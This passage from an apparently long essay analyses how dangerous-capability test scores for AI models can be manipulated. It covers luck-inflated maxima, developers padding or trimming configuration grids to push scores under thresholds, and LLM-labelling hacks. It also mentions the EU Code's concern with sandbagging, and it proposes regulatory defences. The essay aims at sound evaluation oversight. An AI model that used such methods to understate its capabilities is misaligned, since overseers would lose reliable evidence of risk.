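| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| Average of three AI judges with five prompts | 32 | 7 |

With 163 matches per model, averaging over just the five prompts or just the three judges gave 46 points, about the same as human voting. Averaging had to cover both prompts and judges to do clearly better.

For human votes, σ shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so 21 times as many votes divides the 45 points by about 4.6, to give 10. The same calculation for 50 variants and 3,000 votes gives about 12, close to LMArena's 11. The operators therefore seem right about the size of the gain from luck on their site, and 100 points looks far too high.

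Extra matches help much less when there is only one AI judge, because they can't average out the quirks of that judge and its prompt. A developer who runs such a benchmark privately can keep changing the judge or the prompt's wording until the score improves. Naming the judge and prompt in advance would remove most of that freedom. Averaging over several judges and prompts also reduces it, and makes the result depend less on choosing a good judge.

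### Reversing a research finding

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much someone can influence results by choosing the model and prompt. They studied how social scientists use language models to label text, for example to mark sentences in party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher might then use these labels to test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

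Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 such labelling tasks with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They treated the conclusions from existing labels, mostly made by people, as correct. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%. Even using only the seven best models, a researcher could find a false difference in 69.7% of cases and miss a real one in 68.1%.

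These figures describe what a dishonest researcher could do, but an honest one who picked a configuration at random would still reach a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. Prompt style (how detailed the prompt was and whether it included examples) accounted for less than 1% of the variance that Baumann and colleagues could explain. A manipulator can still get the result they want by changing a setting that has little effect on average.

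The false positive rate was highest, at nearly 70%, for hypotheses that fell just short of significance. A capability score near a threshold is probably just as easy to push across it.

### When a low score is convenient

A developer testing for dangerous abilities may prefer a low score, because a score above a capability threshold can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. This concern is based on incentives, since the companies in the Arena case wanted high scores. But picking the lowest score would bias the result as much as picking the highest. The lowest score from 27 equally good configurations falls about two standard deviations below the true rate.

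A developer who wants a low score, however, doesn't need luck, because she can use almost any bad setup, such as the weakest scaffold in Starace's preregistered grid. To raise a score, she needs a setup in which the model solves more tasks, and there may not be one. An understated score is also less likely to be noticed. Customers soon notice if a model is worse than its scores suggested, but people may not discover that a test understated a danger until someone misuses the model.

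Under a fixed protocol, she can name a weak specification. With a grid, she can add weak cells, leave out strong ones or choose a summary that hides the strong ones. Suppose the threshold is 50% and an honest grid has five competent cells.

| Grid | Scores (%) | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five competent cells | 35, 45, 55, 60, 75 | 55 | 75 |
| Four weak cells added | 5, 10, 15, 20, 35, 45, 55, 60, 75 | 35 | 75 |
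| Two strongest cells dropped | 35, 45, 55 | 45 | 55 |
| Both changes | 5, 10, 15, 20, 35, 45, 55 | 20 | 55 |

Adding four weak cells moves the median from above the threshold to below it, although the model is the same and every score is genuine. Two would have been enough. If *a* cells score above the threshold and *b* cells score below it, adding more than *a* − *b* weak cells always moves the median below it.

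A crossed grid is easy to pad because each new option combines with all the others. Adding one line to the test plan for a hopeless scaffold would add 216 cells to the 864-cell grid described earlier.

A developer can lower the maximum by leaving out strong cells, but not by adding weak ones. It could give a respectable reason for the omission, such as that a cell's scaffold was expensive or that few customers use it.

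A faulty configuration can also make a test look meaningless. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance across four wordings. Messing excluded a fifth wording because it changed the answer format. It didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off, and marking them as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share of the variance to 70%. A developer who disliked a result could keep such a configuration and argue that the score depends too much on the prompt to mean anything.

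### What each defence stops

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol | Choosing a specification after seeing the results | Naming a weak specification, or one already tested in private |
| Preregistered grid | Adding or dropping cells after seeing the results | Padding or omissions in the original plan |
| Complete run log | Hiding unwelcome runs | Running only weak configurations |
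| Grid set by an outsider | The developer's control over which cells to include | Gaps in the outsider's knowledge or access |
| Confirmation on held-out tasks | Reporting a high score that was partly luck | Any attempt to make the score too low |

Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering every configuration and reporting all the results. They argue that this prevents selecting results afterwards and requires a finding to hold up across different setups. In a danger test, though, the highest score matters more than agreement across setups, so preregistration is useful mainly because it stops the developer from dropping the highest-scoring configuration after seeing its score.

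Singh and colleagues propose a ban on withdrawing scores, which amounts to a complete run log. Arena could enforce the ban because every vote passes through its site. A developer testing a model on its own computers can leave runs out of its log, so the log is much more trustworthy if an outsider keeps it or can check it against records of the computing used.

An outsider who sets the grid has less reason to make it weak, but may not know which scaffold suits the model or have permission to fine-tune it. The outsider could let the developer add cells but not remove any. This is fairly safe if what counts is the maximum, because extra cells can't lower it.

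Luck inflates the highest score across configurations, so a developer could reasonably object to a decision based on it unless the tester has confirmed the best configuration's result on held-out tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured this inflation on public leaderboards by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points across benchmarks.

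They also developed a correction that uses all the tasks for ranking. It repeatedly draws a smaller random sample of tasks, finds the winner on that sample, and records how far the winner's score there exceeds its score on the full set. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, each sample has 268. Multiplying the average excess by √(268/500), because the full set is less noisy, gives an estimate of how much luck inflates the top score. In the split-half test, this correction reduced the error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

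On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the correction lowers the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this correction. The method accounts for the fact that models tend to succeed on the same tasks, so it should also work for a grid in which one model attempts the same tasks in every cell. That would help testers who have too few tasks to hold any back.

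A held-out test can also give a developer a conveniently low score by chance. If the best configuration has a true pass rate of 60%, it has about a 15% chance of scoring below 50% on 25 held-out tasks. A developer who could keep repeating the confirmation run with new tasks would eventually get a score that low. The plan should therefore allow only one confirmation run and require the developer to report both scores, with their margins of error.

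### Discretion over the grid

The main objection to this is that a grid only moves the developer's discretion up one level, from choosing a cell to choosing the options that define the cells. She could run several grids in private and preregister the one with the lowest scores. Since experts often disagree about which options are equivalent, she could probably defend most of her choices one by one.

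The usual reply is that critics can challenge a choice they can see. With a full grid, they can also check how much the choice of settings affected the result, which they can't do with the single score from a fixed protocol, even though that protocol is visible too. If the developer has padded the grid, a reader can delete the weak cells and recalculate. In the example above, this takes about a minute and restores the median of 55%.

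The reply is weaker when the developer has left something out. Readers may notice that an obvious scaffold is missing, but they can't work out what the model would have scored with it. Critics of the hurricane study could run their own specifications because they had the data, and anyone with enough hardware can do the same for an open-weight model. For a closed model, especially an unreleased one, pointing out a missing configuration achieves little unless someone has the access to run it or the authority to make the developer run it.

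## How a regulator could read a score distribution

The European Commission may have that authority. According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from 2 August 2026 it could request information about general-purpose AI models, demand access to them and order recalls. It is less clear what the Commission would do with a full grid of scores, because current rules deal mainly with how hard companies must test.

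### What the rules ask for

Companies can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models.

That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, requires signatories in Appendix 3 to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model, including through sandbagging. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model in each risk scenario, and the software and tools that ordinary users are expected to have. Their test teams need enough computing power for repeat runs and enough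 engineering support to fix bugs that would artificially lower a score. The appendix gives 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks.

It would be hard to satisfy this with a single specification. A novice with a chatbot and a well-funded group that can fine-tune a stolen model have very different elicitation skills, so each scenario seems to need its own settings. But Appendix 3 doesn't require signatories to report the score under each setting. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code allows estimates of a harm's likelihood and severity to be given as probability distributions, but these are distributions of risk, not of test scores, and a company could base one on a single test score.

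Appendix 2 comes closer to a rule for reading many scores at once. It lets a company skip independent external testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the older one on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The condition covers several benchmarks, but a regulator could apply the same wording to the scores in a grid of test configurations.

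In the United States, NIST published draft voluntary guidance on benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). NIST has apparently not finalised it, since its recent announcements include no final version. They do include a newer draft on measuring "uplift" (how much a model helps people do something), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

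The January draft mentions sensitivity analyses, which check how much a result depends on the test settings, and notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on the best or worst case. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to go further. Princeton researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that agents often failed when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. The comment recommends that testers run each task several times, vary the prompts and the environment systematically, and report how much performance changes. The results would be close to a score distribution, which the draft doesn't appear to require.

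The finished NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included.

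The difference affects the margin of error. Suppose a tester asks each of n questions K times, and the model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ. Let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures the model's inconsistency on a single question, and let B be the variance of pᵢ between questions. The score then has the following variance:

- as an estimate of benchmark accuracy, W/(nK)
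- as an estimate of generalised accuracy, B/n + W/(nK)

If the model has a 10% chance of solving each of 25 tasks and a 70% chance of solving each of another 25, W is 0.15 and B is 0.09. With one attempt per task, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 6.9 for generalised accuracy. With ten attempts per task, it falls to 1.7 for benchmark accuracy but only to 4.6 for generalised accuracy, because repeating the same tasks gives no information about other tasks. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A regulator usually needs generalised accuracy, since attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in the benchmark.

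None of these documents appears to require or recommend reporting a distribution of scores across settings. Developers also vary in how much they disclose about elicitation. In a table called *EU AI Code of Practice*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers reported about 2025 models with the elicitation rules in Appendix 3. Anthropic reported adjusting token limits, giving the model five attempts on some virology questions and rewriting prompts after studying failures. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts per task in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI reported 12 attempts on hacking challenges but didn't specify in its system card which tests used scaffolding or custom training.

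The table has only "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Of those five, the Commission's page lists only xAI as having signed the safety chapter. Practice may have changed with the 2026 models. Even the fuller disclosures mostly list techniques and give a regulator little idea of how much each one changed the score.

### Forty-eight cells and a threshold

Suppose a company submits a full grid. The grid crosses three prompts, four scaffolds and four versions of a model (the released version and three fine-tuned ones), which makes 48 cells. The company runs 50 tasks in each cell, or 2,400 runs in total. It must add safeguards if the model can solve more than 50% of such tasks.

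Suppose also that the model's true success rate is 40% in every cell, and that each cell has its own tasks, so the errors are independent. The standard error of one score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. The highest of the 48 scores should be roughly 55%, about 2.2 standard errors above the true rate, by the same best-of-K arithmetic that applied to Meta's variants. The exact binomial calculation gives 55.6%.

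In a single cell, the model has a 5.7% chance of solving 26 or more of the 50 tasks. But across 48 cells, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.943⁴⁸, or about 94%. A regulator who acted on the highest score would almost always demand safeguards for this model, although its true success rate is below the threshold in every configuration.

The company can correct for this by rerunning the top cells on new tasks. If it reruns the top three on 100 new tasks each, luck from the first round doesn't carry over, and each cell has a 1.7% chance of scoring above 50%. The chance that at least one of them does is about 5%. The extra 300 runs add an eighth to the cost.

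This procedure would still catch most models that are dangerous. Suppose one cell has a true rate of 60% and the other 47 stay at 40%. The strong cell would finish in the top three about 89% of the time, and would then score above 50% on the fresh tasks 97% of the time, so the procedure would detect it in about 86% of cases. The detection rate would be lower if the strong cell's true rate were only just above the threshold.

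Most real grids use the same tasks in every cell, so the errors are correlated. If half the tasks have a 10% success rate and half have a 70% rate in every cell, as in the earlier example, the expected maximum falls from about 55% to 52%. But the tester may have chosen tasks that are easier or harder than average for this model, which would move all 48 scores up or down together. The average of the whole grid would have a standard error of about 4.3 points, compared with 1.0 if the errors were independent, and adding more cells would barely reduce that error. Fresh tasks therefore remove the luck in the winning cell's score and also provide a second sample of tasks.

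Someone has to write those tasks and keep them from the developer. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a partial precedent, a new programme in which NIST tests models on data they have not been exposed to. The programme will start with models that process both images and text.

### Six ways to reach a decision

A regulator also has to decide which feature of the distribution to compare with the threshold. The table shows roughly what each rule would produce for two grids, again assuming independent errors. The first is the flat grid above, with a true rate of 40% everywhere. The second is a spiked grid, in which one fine-tuned version works unusually well in one scaffold and solves 65% of tasks there under all three prompts, while the true rate in the other 45 cells is 35%.

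| Decision rule | Flat grid | Spiked grid |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all cells | 40% | 37% |
| 90th percentile (the fifth-highest score) | 49% | 47% |
| Share of cells scoring above 50% | 6% | 7% |
| Highest score | 56% | 71% |
| Confirmed maximum (highest of the top three on fresh tasks) | 44% | 69% |
| Confirmed maximum without fine-tuning | 44% | 39% |

Only the spiked grid describes a model that can cross the threshold, yet its mean and 90th percentile are lower than the flat grid's. Three cells out of 48 have little effect on either statistic. The 90th percentile is appealing because, unlike the maximum, it doesn't keep rising as the tester adds equally good cells. It works well if the strong configurations fill at least a tenth of the grid, but that depends on how the tester built the grid.

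The highest raw score is above 50% for both grids, so a regulator can't use it to distinguish a lucky score from a dangerous capability. The confirmed maximum is on the correct side of 50% for each grid. It is still too high, but only by about four points, because it is the best of three reruns.

The last row covers an attacker who can choose prompts and build scaffolds but can't fine-tune the model. He can reach only 12 of the 48 cells, none of them dangerous. This rule fits the wording of the EU Code best, because signatories have to match the attackers' skills in each scenario. A company could conclude that the spiked model is below the threshold as a closed product but above it if someone steals the weights, then decide how much to spend on guarding them.

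This rule's weakness is that attackers' resources change. The price of computing falls, people publish good scaffolds, and a developer may open a fine-tuning service. A model that was safe from a certain kind of attacker in January may not be safe from them in June. By then, a single score for the January attacker would be of little use, but a regulator with the full grid can at least move more cells into the affordable group and reread the results without waiting for a new test.

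The share of cells above the line is the easiest of these figures to misread, because "7% of configurations are dangerous" can be mistaken for a 7% risk. The share is nearly the same for both grids, with about three of 48 cells scoring above 50% in each. Those scores are due to chance in the flat grid, but nearly all of them reflect true success rates above 50% in the spiked grid.

Even with the luck removed, the share wouldn't be a probability of harm. Reading it as one is the "illusion of probability" that Rohrer and colleagues warn about. Attackers look for a cell that works instead of picking one at random, and once somebody finds it, others can copy it.

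The chance of harm depends mostly on things outside the grid. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a group able to use the dangerous configuration attempts an attack this year, and a 65% chance that such an attack would work. The chance of a successful attack is then 6.5%. If the chance of an attempt were 50%, the chance of a successful attack would be 32.5%. The share of cells above the line is 7% in both cases. A company that gives the EU a probability distribution for harm needs estimates of who might attack and how well defences would hold, which it can't get from test scores.

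### Showing that a model is safe, or that it isn't

If a regulator wants statistical proof before acting, it matters who has to prove which claim. Proving that every cell is below 50% takes a different test from proving the opposite, that at least one cell is above 50%.

To claim that every cell is below the 50% line, the company tests each of the 48 cells separately, with a 5% risk of error, and makes the claim only if all of them pass. It doesn't need to correct for running 48 tests. If the claim is false, at least one cell has a true rate of 50% or more, and that cell has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test by luck. Requiring the other 47 to pass can't raise the chance of a false claim. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

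A claim that some cell is above the line needs a stricter test, because each cell adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the true success rate is exactly 50% in every cell. Each cell then has a 3.2% chance of showing 32 or more successes in 50 tasks, which would normally count as significant. With 48 independent cells, the chance that at least one does so is about 80%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% risk by 48, so each cell is tested at about the 0.1% level.

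| Claim | Result needed with 50 tasks per cell |
|---|---|
| Every cell is below 50% | At most 18 solved (36%) in all 48 cells |
| One cell, named in advance, is above 50% | At least 32 solved (64%) in that cell |
| At least one of the 48 cells is above 50% | At least 37 solved (74%) in any cell |

If the highest score is from 38% to 72%, the grid proves neither claim. The highest score will usually fall in this range for both example grids. Whether the company must add safeguards then depends on who has the burden of proof. It must add them if it has to show that the model is safe, but not if the regulator has to show that the model is dangerous.

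The original grid, with 50 tasks per cell, can clear a model far below the threshold but not one with a true rate of 40%. In the flat grid, where every cell has that rate, the model has a 34% chance of solving 18 tasks or fewer in any one cell, and practically no chance of doing so in all 48. The company would need about 440 tasks per cell, or 21,000 runs in total, to have an 80% chance of passing. A much weaker model, with a true rate of 20% in every cell, would pass the original grid about 89% of the time.

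Proving danger takes less testing than proving safety, because the regulator can concentrate on the highest-scoring cells. In the spiked grid, the chance that at least one of the three strong cells solves at least 37 of its 50 tasks is about 31%. But if the tester reruns the top three cells on 100 fresh tasks each, she needs to correct for only three tests, so a score of 62% is enough. She would succeed about 99% of the time. Rerunning only the top three can't prove safety, because a dangerous cell may have scored low by chance in the first round and been left out.

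A statistical model of the whole grid could reduce the testing needed to show that an AI system is safe. Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models, which analyse all the results together and can estimate accuracy more precisely, though they need more assumptions. A tester could extend the method from questions to settings, so that each cell's estimate also drew on cells with the same prompt or scaffold. But the model could hide the exceptions that matter. If it assumes that the version and the scaffold each add a fixed number of points, it predicts a score of about 48% for the three cells in the spiked grid whose true rate is 65%, and a company could then report that every cell is below the line. Any such analysis should therefore allow for interactions between settings.

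Even a successful proof of safety doesn't cover methods missing from the grid. The Code partly addresses this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies set their own risk tiers but must apply them with safety margins that account for under-elicitation.

A margin also makes false alarms more likely. If a company acts when a confirmed score is above 45% instead of 50%, a cell with a true rate of 52% triggers safeguards 90% of the time when rerun on 100 tasks, up from 62%. But the chance that the flat grid triggers them rises from 5% to 34%. The margin may well be worthwhile if the burden of safeguards is small compared with the harm they prevent.

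### Does a distribution make the duty vague?

The most practical objection is that a company either has to add safeguards or doesn't, and 48 scores don't determine which. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, argues that "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient". But he is talking about describing a system, and a legal duty also needs a point at which it begins.

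A distribution also lets a company and its critics argue from different figures. In the spiked grid, the company can quote the mean of 37% and its critics the maximum of 71%. Both figures are accurate, and each side can defend its choice. Choosing the statistic after seeing the scores is another forking path. Official guidance offers little help, because the International Network's advice for testers does not cover how to interpret results.

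Both problems become much smaller if the regulator fixes a headline rule before the test. For example, the rule could require the company to add safeguards if any of the top three cells scores above 50% on 100 fresh tasks. This gives a yes or no answer that the company can't avoid by quoting the mean. The regulator can then use the other scores to judge whether the grid was set up competently. If all the cells with one scaffold score near zero, the regulator might ask the company to repair that scaffold before relying on the result.

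Signatories to the EU Code could include such a rule in their safety frameworks, which already have to set out their criteria for acceptable risk. Each signatory gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it, and must keep a dated log of what changed in each update and why. Including the decision rule in the framework could therefore, in effect, preregister it.

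However, a company can confirm its framework as late as two weeks before putting the model on the market, when it may have finished most of its testing. It could choose the criteria after seeing the scores. An update made at that stage would appear in the log, but there would be no earlier version to compare a first framework with. The rule would be more useful to the AI Office if companies had to submit the framework before running the grid.

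Even with a headline rule, the company and the regulator can disagree about which cells belong in the grid, such as whether a scaffold is realistic or whether attackers could afford to fine-tune. Those arguments seem worth having as long as they happen before the test and somebody can make the final decision.

### Publishing without a recipe

In the spiked grid, attackers could use a fully labelled table to learn which fine-tuned version and which scaffold to copy, without testing the other 45 cells. Removing the labels hides those details, but an attacker who sees three scores near 65% and 45 near 35% still learns that a much better setup exists and is worth looking for. If the report also mentions that the grid used three prompts, the attacker might guess from the three high scores that the wording hardly matters, and concentrate on the scaffold and the training. Removing the labels also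 takes away readers' main protection against a padded grid, because they can't exclude the weak cells without knowing which configurations those cells represent.

The best compromise is probably a confidential annex. The company would publish the rule, the verdict and perhaps the rough range of scores, but send the labelled grid only to the regulator and any independent testers. EU law already protects information that companies send to the AI Office under the Code. The independent testers that the Code usually requires must also agree to protect commercial secrets, so they could check the annex without publishing it. These checks depend on a few people being competent and independent, so they are a weaker safeguard than letting anyone recalculate the result, but they are much better than relying on the company alone.

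The secrecy can be temporary. The Code's rules on outside research are one example, since companies must normally let outside evaluators publish within 30 business days, with longer delays if the risk is high, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A regulator could release the full grid once its configurations are widely known or the model is no longer near the frontier. For an open-weight model the wait might have to be much longer, since the developer can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

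The decision rule is safer to publish than the cells, because an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a regulator reruns the top three configurations and compares them with 50%. But when the US government announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, it didn't release the document, the metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Without the metrics, outsiders can't tell whether a model is judged by its average score, its highest score or something else.
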